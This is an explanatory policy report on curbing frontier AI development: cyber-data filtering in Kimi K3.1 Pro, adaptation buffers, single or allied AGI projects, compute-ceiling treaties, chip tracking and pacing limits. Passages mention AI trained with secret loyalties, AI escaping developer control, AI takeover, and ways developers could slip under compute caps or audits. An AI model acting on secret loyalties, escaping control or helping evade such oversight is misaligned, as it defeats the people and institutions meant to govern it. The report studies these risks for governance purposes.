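Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from the model's training text and practice exercises, hoping to weaken its hacking while keeping its general programming ability. On the company's internal test, in which a model must find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment, the filtered model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the measures (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut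 its hacking skills* that the previous model had scored 33%.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and the published version still performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the British government's tests. Hacking depends heavily on general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering might work better for a subject that overlaps less with everyday uses, such as handling dangerous viruses. Someone who has the weights can also train a missing skill back in, and Moonshot's scores don't show how much that would cost.

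Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber ability. If that limit is whatever the best existing model can do, it rises each time a closed developer builds a better one, and Moonshot could publish more dangerous models and still stay within it.

### Preparing for spread instead of preventing it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She objects to the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* because it tries to keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely while the cost of that capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough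 plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that a permanent ban on an AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year, and would finally have to cover gaming computers.

She proposes instead treating the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Power companies could repair their systems, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for this kind of adaptation as a complement to controls on development and diffusion. They noted that such controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that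 they block useful applications along with harmful ones.

Others make the same case by pointing to the effort that restriction takes. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military force, even though there was a scarce material to control. The International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to resemble fraud prevention more, with banks and their customers hardening their systems against attackers nobody can disarm.

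The idea got a partial test in 2026, when Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start may have been enough for such defenders. They do not expect the same in biology, where vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer to prepare than a software update. If open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a government that waits for a dangerous biological model before preparing will be too late. Toner would prepare based on forecasts instead. She judged in 2025 that the buffer period had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

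Toner disagrees with advocates of nonproliferation less than her title suggests. She supports delaying the release of open models because the delay lengthens the buffer, and she says that many advocates, when pressed, also turn out to want a delay of a year or two. She thinks export controls can work against "frontier targets", such as the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips needed for a frontier training run, though they cannot stop someone from stacking eight processors in a basement. She does reject a permanent barrier against misuse. The measured lags support her on that point, but they also suggest that the buffer is shorter than the "couple of years" she assumed between a world-class cluster and a gaming laptop.

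A buffer is useful only if people prepare during it. Toner concedes that several new threats arriving within a few years could overwhelm any preparation, and that some defences may be too hard to build in time. She does not extend the argument to AI that escapes its developers' control. People have long experience adapting to criminals using new tools, she writes, but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

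## Putting frontier development in one or a few projects

Chip controls, secrecy and weight security each block one route to the frontier, and each leaves gaps. A government could limit the number of developers more directly by putting frontier work in a single organisation and denying everyone else the means to compete. Unlike export controls, this would also remove companies already at the frontier.

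Most people who propose putting frontier development in one or a few projects have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind. The research organisation Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a national project run by one government, which in most discussions is the American one. Alongside his chip agreement, Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for middle-sized economies to build frontier models together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project with a monopoly, modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications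 satellite network.

| Design | Who joins | Who decides | Who holds the weights | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One state and its companies | That state | The project, under state security | Allies get whatever access the state grants |
| Allied partnership | The US, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and AI and chip companies | The US, after consulting the others | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | Other developers wait for older chips, and China stays shut out |
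| Middle-power partnership | States with talent and computing power but too little of either to lead alone | Appointed managers, overseen by members | Left to the founders | No restrictions |
| Exclusive international project | Nine founding states, with others invited to buy in | Votes by share, 52% of them American | Founders each hold an encrypted part | No training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission |

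Belfield thinks the United States is very unlikely to nationalise its AI companies, because buying them would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition. In the partnership he proposes, the companies would stay private and earn profits, as Lockheed Martin does in the F-35 fighter programme, where allies share the costs under American leadership. A company could still legally train a frontier model by itself, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. Everyone else could buy those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Belfield expects this to reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

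He compares the partnership to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations. The partnership could offer access to its models over the internet, or send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in member states, which would adapt the models and sell access. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into them. The second option limits the number of developers more tightly than the number of organizations holding weights, and each licensed body would be another place from which weights could leak.

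Forethought's proposed project would give the United States 52% of the votes and the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) 15% between them. Countries that comply with the rules would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Washington could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, or at least six of the nine. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, just enough to make major decisions without anyone else. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that Washington is more likely to accept partners whose influence covers only a few decisions.

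Non-members that respect the limit on training compute would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project will not use AI against their sovereignty. Those that exceed it would lose all AI-related trade. The project could train above the limit, so the scheme restricts who may advance and leaves the project's members to decide how far.

The middle-power design would increase the number of frontier developers. Abecassis and colleagues worry that countries without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can cut off, or use less AI and fall behind. According to Epoch AI figures they cite, in October 2025 the United States had AI chips equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. The European Union plans five centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027,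 and the partnership would rely on new methods to close the remaining gap. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with far less hardware, so the plan has some chance of working. Abecassis and colleagues also expect that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology, which would help it spread.

### Whether fewer developers race less

AI Impacts argues that companies would be less likely to believe they are in a race if they had fewer competitors. It therefore favours horizontal integration, in which companies that do the same work merge or cooperate. It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's speculation that DeepMind, now part of Google, once wanted to gather all the AI talent in one place so that safety-conscious leaders could check things at their leisure.

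AI Impacts opposes vertical integration, in which one company controls successive stages of production. It imagines five companies without competitors, one each to make the chips, maintain the operating systems, collect the data, train the base models and fine-tune them. If one became alarmed and slowed down, the others could not replace it, so any of them could make AI development harder, though none could stop it alone. If all five merged, whether development slowed would depend on the caution of one management.

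Belfield's partnership would combine AI developers with companies in their chip supply chain, since he lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company as possible partners alongside Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. That would remove much of the check that AI Impacts values. Some of it would remain because the Netherlands and Taiwan could still withdraw, and Belfield counts on that threat to keep Washington considerate.

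A merger may also reduce racing less than it seems to. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside one project can race each other, and that regulation could restrain companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

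A merged project would also have more chips than any of its parts, so it might advance faster. Suppose four equal companies put all their training compute into one run. By the follower-lag formula, they would reach a given capability ln 4 / ln g years earlier than any of them could alone, which is about 15 months if training costs fall threefold a year and 7 months if they fall tenfold. But the merger would also lose the benefit of competing ideas. If this slowed the yearly fall in cost from threefold to twofold, the head start would be gone after ln 4 / (ln 3 − ln 2), or 3.4 years. Nobody has measured how much a merger would slow innovation, so it could speed up or slow down progress overall.

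Belfield expects government-grade security to hurt recruitment and slow research further. He describes windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, and vetting of employees' finances and private lives.

Forethought notes that a faster American project could even reduce racing with China, because a longer lead leaves more time to pause when the technology becomes dangerous. But China could respond by merging its own developers. By Epoch AI's figures, China's pooled chips would nearly match those of one American company with a quarter of the American total, about 270,000. China might also blockade Taiwan or try harder to steal the model weights. A US government that had justified the American merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to use its lead for a pause.

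Belfield proposes including allies in a national project to reassure rivals. A rival might fear that an American president would secretly order a surprise attack using the project's AI, but such a plan would be much harder to hide if several governments and companies had to take part. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run starts, how long it lasts and how much compute it uses, and they could pass some of this on to Beijing. This is a good argument for preferring an allied project to a purely American one, but a weaker argument for merging at all, since separate companies that report their training runs to a regulator could supply the same information.

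Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven criteria. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The private and national projects have the same total rank. The ranks are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate and does not claim settle it.

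### Power in few hands

A company with rivals has to sell its best models, or customers will go elsewhere. A single project would not face this pressure, so it could keep its strongest systems for itself and leave everyone else with weaker ones. Forethought regards this as the main danger of a single Western project. It also argues that fewer people outside the project would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It expects a single project to be more closely tied to the government, because a president could give it more attention than each of several projects.

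At the extreme, a small group could use the project to seize power and keep it. A coup ordinarily needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and sufficiently capable AI could do part of their work. Forethought is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person while it appears to serve the public. Engineers at a rival company might notice this, but if there is only one project, almost nobody outside it could check.

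The Manhattan Project shows how little scrutiny a national project can receive. According to Belfield, the American government hid part of the funding in an account unknown to Congress, the cabinet and the vice president, and held no public debate on whether to use the bomb. He expects an allied partnership to be more open, because allies and investors will not pay for something they cannot examine. That would make it harder for leaders to act in secret, but the US government would still make the final decisions.

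A charter could limit the project's power. Forethought suggests that the project do only the basic training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with many companies that adapt them and compete for customers. The charter could also bar the project from political lobbying and from buying stakes in the media. But the people in charge can reverse these policies once they are powerful enough, whereas a company cannot abolish its competitors by changing its own rules.

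The Intelsat plan has harder safeguards. Each founding state would hold part of the encrypted weights, split by a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, so that a set number of parts could recover the weights but fewer would reveal nothing. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. Splitting the weights protects stored copies, but the project must combine the parts to run the model, so the switches matter more against abuse from inside the project. Forethought concedes that the US government might not accept the switches. A milder version would let each founding state own some of the chips and destroy only those.

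In its 2026 series, Forethought also considers the possibility that AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. This is one reason its draft treaty is temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

Concentration also means that every product built on the project's model could inherit a flaw in its training, and there would be no rival model built by other methods for comparison. Belfield warns that a single approach to training could have unintended consequences of this kind.

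The effect on theft is less clear. If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of having their model weights stolen, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them will. A merged project is safer only if its own risk is below 23%. It would probably be better protected than any of the five, but it would also be the only target worth a foreign intelligence service's full effort. Forethought adds that a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

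Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though Forethought calls this very uncertain. Its note puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%. People who think such a catastrophe is much more likely have more reason to accept concentrated power, but only if merging projects would reduce the risk, which Forethought doubts. It also thinks that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

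Forethought's later note tentatively concludes that an international project would be better than the alternatives, including a purely American one. Its author has since grown more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make companies build AI that behaves as intended. In January 2026 Forethought said it did not plan to pursue the research further.

### Concentration without any rule

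Markets may reduce the number of developers even if no government does. Training a model costs a great deal once, and serving one more customer costs little, so a developer with many customers can spread the cost further. If developers shared the market equally,

largest number that can cover their costs = total revenue ÷ cost of staying at the frontier

If total revenue is $100 billion and each developer's costs are $20 billion, the market can support five developers. If costs double while revenue grows by half, it can support only three. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that such estimates are rough. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, say that rising costs push the market towards a natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone most cheaply,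 while growing demand pushes it the other way. They do not claim to know which effect will be stronger.

When Korinek and Vipra wrote, the market had moved away from monopoly. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that outscored the original version. xAI, founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months. The leaders still change places in late 2026, so no company has yet come to dominate the market. Korinek and Vipra think using AI in AI research could lead to one company dominating, because the developer with the best internal models may pull further ahead with each generation.

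Large companies have also absorbed smaller ones without formally buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important reason for these deals.

Competition law discourages deliberate mergers. AI Impacts observes that antitrust authorities usually tolerate vertical integration and object to horizontal integration, and it recommends the reverse for a dangerous technology. The usual approach makes sense when faster progress and lower prices are plainly good. In July 2024 the American, British and EU competition authorities jointly raised concerns about partnerships between AI companies and about concentrated control of chips, data and talent.

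The same law can affect separate companies that want to slow down together. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models for safety reasons, a court could treat the agreement as a cartel that restricts supply. Each company could still delay on its own, but it would risk losing customers to the others.

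Many remedies for monopoly would also give more organisations access to dangerous capabilities. Korinek and Vipra discuss compulsory sharing of research results, support for open-source models and quick access for outsiders to the leaders' best tools. Forethought suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would cap the leader's advantage, but every buyer would then hold the weights too. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that governments may have to sacrifice some competition if AI comes to pose serious safety risks.

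A legislature could exempt an official project from antitrust law, while a merger that companies arranged themselves would face the usual review. A project closely tied to the state therefore has the clearest legal path, but Forethought worries most about the concentration of power in projects of that kind. Forethought mentions an alternative in which the companies would stay separate and each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

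## Ceilings on training compute

A compute ceiling bans every training run that uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). It would hold back even the strongest developer, whereas a merged project could still advance as far as its members wanted. It is the simplest way to limit how far developers advance, because inspectors only need to count FLOP and do not have to judge what a model can do or who deserves to build it.

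The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

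### The 10²⁴ FLOP agreement

The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. In the middle band, the developer must show inspectors its code and data, and either country's inspectors can refuse approval. Less precise operations count in full toward the limits, even though a chip can do more of them per second.

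To make the count enforceable, the draft gives countries 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A hidden cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check for forbidden training. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

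The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much stronger or cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. Surprise inspections need the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own soil. Scher and colleagues rely instead on continued independent checks by the two countries' intelligence services, and on force as a last resort. Members could impose sanctions on a project heading towards superintelligence, then sabotage it, and finally attack its data centres. A member could leave on 12 months' notice but would have to give up its large chip clusters. This would close the loophole in the NPT that lets a country acquire the technology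 and then withdraw.

### How far below the frontier the line lies

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI used 66 times the limit for GPT-5, and Moonshot used nearly six times the limit for Kimi K2.5 despite having far fewer chips. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The treaty would let people keep using these models, since nobody can recall published weights.

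A new model trained at the line would therefore start out much weaker than the models people already have. Scher and colleagues set it low because they expect better algorithms to make up the difference. Cheaper chips don't help here, because the rule counts operations and not dollars. If algorithms alone cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor g each year, then

years until a run at the ceiling matches today's largest = ln(largest run ÷ ceiling) / ln g

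For Grok 4's training run and a ceiling of 10²⁴, this gives 5.7 years if g is 3, 2.7 years if g is 10, and 1.5 years if g is 60. The range matters a lot for a treaty meant to last decades.

### A higher cap, enforced by the chips

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher, 10²⁷ FLOP, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on any running AI system, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build smarter-than-human AI.

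His caps are meant to stop runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent human-level general AI, which could still do great damage. To address that risk, he proposes strict liability, under which the developer of a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for the harm the system causes, even if no one can prove negligence.

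Other proposals fall in between. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI development, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would send all frontier work through one international body. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the numbers in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Supervision starts at | Speed prohibited above |
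|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No cap |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | No cap |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

No known model had reached Aguirre's cap when he published it in March 2025, so it would not have stopped anyone immediately. A training run has probably reached it since. Grok 4 used half the compute the cap allows, and the largest runs grow fivefold each year, so they would reach the cap about five months after Grok 4. Epoch AI knows of no run larger than Grok 4's, but the leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

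Aguirre would have the chips enforce the caps. The secret key that makes location checks possible could also make a chip stop working without a correctly signed instruction. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could then license a fixed number of operations, after which the chip would stop until it received new permission. The governor could also list which chips each chip may connect to, which would cap the size of clusters because training a large model needs very fast links between chips. Several governors could share the authority, so that no company or state could switch a chip on alone. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission.

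With such a system, most data centres would not need a resident inspector, and a first version could run on existing chips after a software update. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be secure enough, because they think the owners of today's chips could get round remote controls or decline the update. They cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, so their treaty starts with on-site inspectors. Aguirre's method may be good enough for a cap meant to restrain law-abiding companies, but it is much weaker for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because each would assume the other was trying to break it.

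### Which clusters inspectors can find

A lower ceiling is harder to enforce because a developer can break it with a smaller cluster. The table assumes, as before, that each H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Hidden cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 317 years | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container |
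| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years | Cooling towers far too large for the building |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months | Very hard to conceal |

Breaking Aguirre's cap within a year would take a cluster that satellites can probably see, while hardware that fits in a shipping container is enough to break the 10²⁴ limit. The satellite evidence is thin because it rests on one open-source classifier. In its sample, the classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, though Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

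Enforcing the low limit therefore depends on knowing where the chips went. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, and a hundred of those could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in four months. New chips are easier to control because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly find that if the threshold were lowered, the search for hidden clusters would fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would still work.

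Declared data centres pose a separate problem if a government decides to ignore the treaty, because the largest known site, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 minutes. Lee (2025) estimates that the largest data centre at the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expects a Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the world's AI chips and dismantling the industry that makes them could give other countries a decade or more to respond if one country cheated. They decided against it because people would lose the services that already run on those chips.

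### Ways under the ceiling

Better algorithms erode any fixed ceiling, for reasons described in the cost model of Pilz, Heim and Brown. To hold capability constant, the ceiling has to fall by the factor g every year. If g is 3, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP reaches 10²² in just over four years, and 16 unregistered H100s can do that much computation in a week. If the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually be enough to reach the same capability, and Scher and colleagues regard monitoring those as morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that would give inspectors little warning.

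Much of a model's ability comes from post-training, in which the model practises tasks or learns from selected examples after the main run. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss this. The draft treaty counts both, but it does not specify whether successive runs on the same old model add up, and it does not require reports of runs below 10²² FLOP. Someone might therefore improve a published model in many small steps. Aguirre's accounting would add these steps together, because it totals every computation that fed into a model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning, and the training of any larger model from which the developer distilled it. That last item would be hard to count if a follower distilled a leader's model without knowing how much compute the leader had used.

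A developer can also get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it compute for longer. Aguirre's caps cover this as well. A system that ran at the full 10²⁰ FLOP per second and kept building on its own results would use up the allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days. The draft treaty has no such cap, but its definition of a large cluster does include a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3 takes up more than twice that much memory, so the limit has the useful side effect that people could run the largest open-weight models only in monitored facilities, unless they compressed them heavily.

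The use of existing models matters more now than when Scher and colleagues wrote. They argued that governments had to impose a halt before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, because after that they would have to police the use of models as well as their training. In August 2025 they saw no obvious sign that existing models could automate research to that degree. If Amodei is right that AI progress has since sped up mainly because models help to build their successors, a ban on large training runs would not stop people from using those models to improve algorithms, and inspectors would have to monitor how the models were used. The draft allows for such monitoring in principle, but nobody yet knows how hard it would be.

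Finally, a developer could split a run among sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to require registration, would together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week if they worked as efficiently as one cluster. The draft treaty forbids this by counting chips that share a job as one cluster, wherever they are. Slow connections between sites currently make such training difficult, and the draft also bans research that would make it easier. Enforcement would still depend on finding the sites.

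### Lowering the line and restricting research

Both designs let the authorities lower the ceiling. Under the draft treaty, a technical body would test the models that developers train in the permitted band to measure how capable a model can now be trained with a given amount of compute. Its director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also recommends using capability tests to reset the threshold. But each reduction means inspectors must also search for smaller clusters, which they are least likely to find.

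Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow algorithmic progress itself, although they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". The ceiling would slow it a little, since some ideas can be validated only in large runs. The effect would be small, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which examines the techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP. A team could do similar work without exceeding the training limit or appearing on the chip register.

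*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a research ban. It lists 28 mechanisms, which differ mainly in how soon anyone could use them.

| Readiness | Mechanism | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Secret projects |
| Usable now | Intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers | Secret projects |
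| Usable now | Statements signed by several employees | Careless violations, but not a determined cheat |
| Needs development | AI that reviews code at known laboratories | Banned experiments, without exposing trade secrets |
| Needs development | Checks on what models write while they run | Models that do banned research |
| Needs development | Review of training runs for unfamiliar methods | Use of secretly developed algorithms |

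The last check would not require inspectors to find the laboratory where a new algorithm came from. A secret team may discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it needs a large cluster to get the most out of it. Most large clusters would be under inspection, and inspectors could compare each training program with the list of approved methods.

Staffing is another weak point for a secret project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Most would probably obey a law that carried prison sentences. The June paper's informal guess is that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, which is a generous assumption, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 12% or less, and models trained at the 10²⁴ limit would take more than fifty years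 to reach Grok 4's level instead of under six.

The estimate assumes that people do the research. Once models can do most of it, a secret project needs chips but hardly any staff, so there are fewer people who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. The June paper therefore ranks undeclared data centres as the hardest problem. It also warns that governments could abuse these powers to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science, a risk that grows as the ban reaches further into ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but people who doubt that superintelligence is near have little reason to accept that risk of abuse.

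### Why a ceiling for everyone also limits numbers

A ceiling that binds every developer also keeps newcomers from passing it. Anyone may train below the ceiling, except those whom American or Chinese inspectors turn down in the supervised band. If the ceiling were set far below the existing frontier, companies that already have stronger closed models could keep selling them, while no newcomer could train an equal until algorithms improved. The draft would thus freeze the list of leaders at its starting date, much as the NPT fixed its list of nuclear-weapon states.

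A ceiling that applies to only some developers gives the rest time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The treaty they propose would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out.

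Thresholds that only trigger duties, such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP, do not have this effect. Misreported compute also does less harm under them than under a ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking the compute developers report. A developer that understates its figure escapes some obligations under a duty threshold, but under a ban a single hidden run could produce the system the ban exists to prevent. A fixed duty threshold covers more models as training runs grow, and some experts want to raise the European one to 10²⁶. A ceiling, by contrast, has to come down as algorithms improve.

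## Limits on pace and limits triggered by evaluations

A compute ceiling does little to slow a developer that uses its current model to build the next one, and by late 2026 the leaders owe a good part of their speed to doing this. METR, which has had Anthropic's agreement since October to assess its models and safety practices, estimated that the company was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate led all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to expect fully automated AI research in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work down. The main proposals of 2026 therefore limit how fast the leaders may improve their models, or let them take the next step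 only after tests.

### What the employees asked for in July

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify how fast development should go.

Signatories and others then argued over how pacing differs from a pause. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. Pacing, in his reading, means keeping the brakes working and not adding a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes him along with others who admit they don't know how to measure the speed limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks this vagueness distorts the politics, because opponents attack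 things nobody wants and supporters promise benefits that no known mechanism would deliver.

The AI Futures Project proposed four mechanisms about a week after the letter, ordered from the easiest to the hardest to run. It suggested that the government work through them in that order, choosing either the second or the third but not both.

### A pause, then shares of compute

The first option is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. If the government enforced it with a customer share of 100%, auditing would be simple, since any chip not serving a customer would have to be idle. A company could still stockpile training data to use after the ban ends and make its existing models cheaper to run. The project regards the ban as a stopgap that the government could impose at once, with almost no preparation.

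The second option, which sets minimum shares of compute for outside customers (70%) and published safety research (25%), needs two audits. For the customer share, auditors with the access of a privileged employee check that the work is really for outsiders. A company could evade this audit by letting another firm run its model to produce training data and then buying the data back, so that research is recorded as sales. It could also train on the logs of its customers' conversations. The project proposes that companies give up both practices.

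The safety share is harder to enforce because much research makes models both safer and stronger, and a company knows far better than a regulator which one it is aiming for. The project would have auditors check that the research is published instead of judging its purpose. A company that used this compute to strengthen its models would then pay the whole cost and hand the results to its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its production code out of its safety experiments, which makes them less useful. The project would therefore start the share at about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to 25% once the rules seemed to work.

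By November, members of the project had simplified the scheme. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that a cap then limit the share used for capabilities research. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. A 15% cap would leave it less than a quarter of its former capabilities research compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway automated research by a year. They add that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to build a more durable regime.

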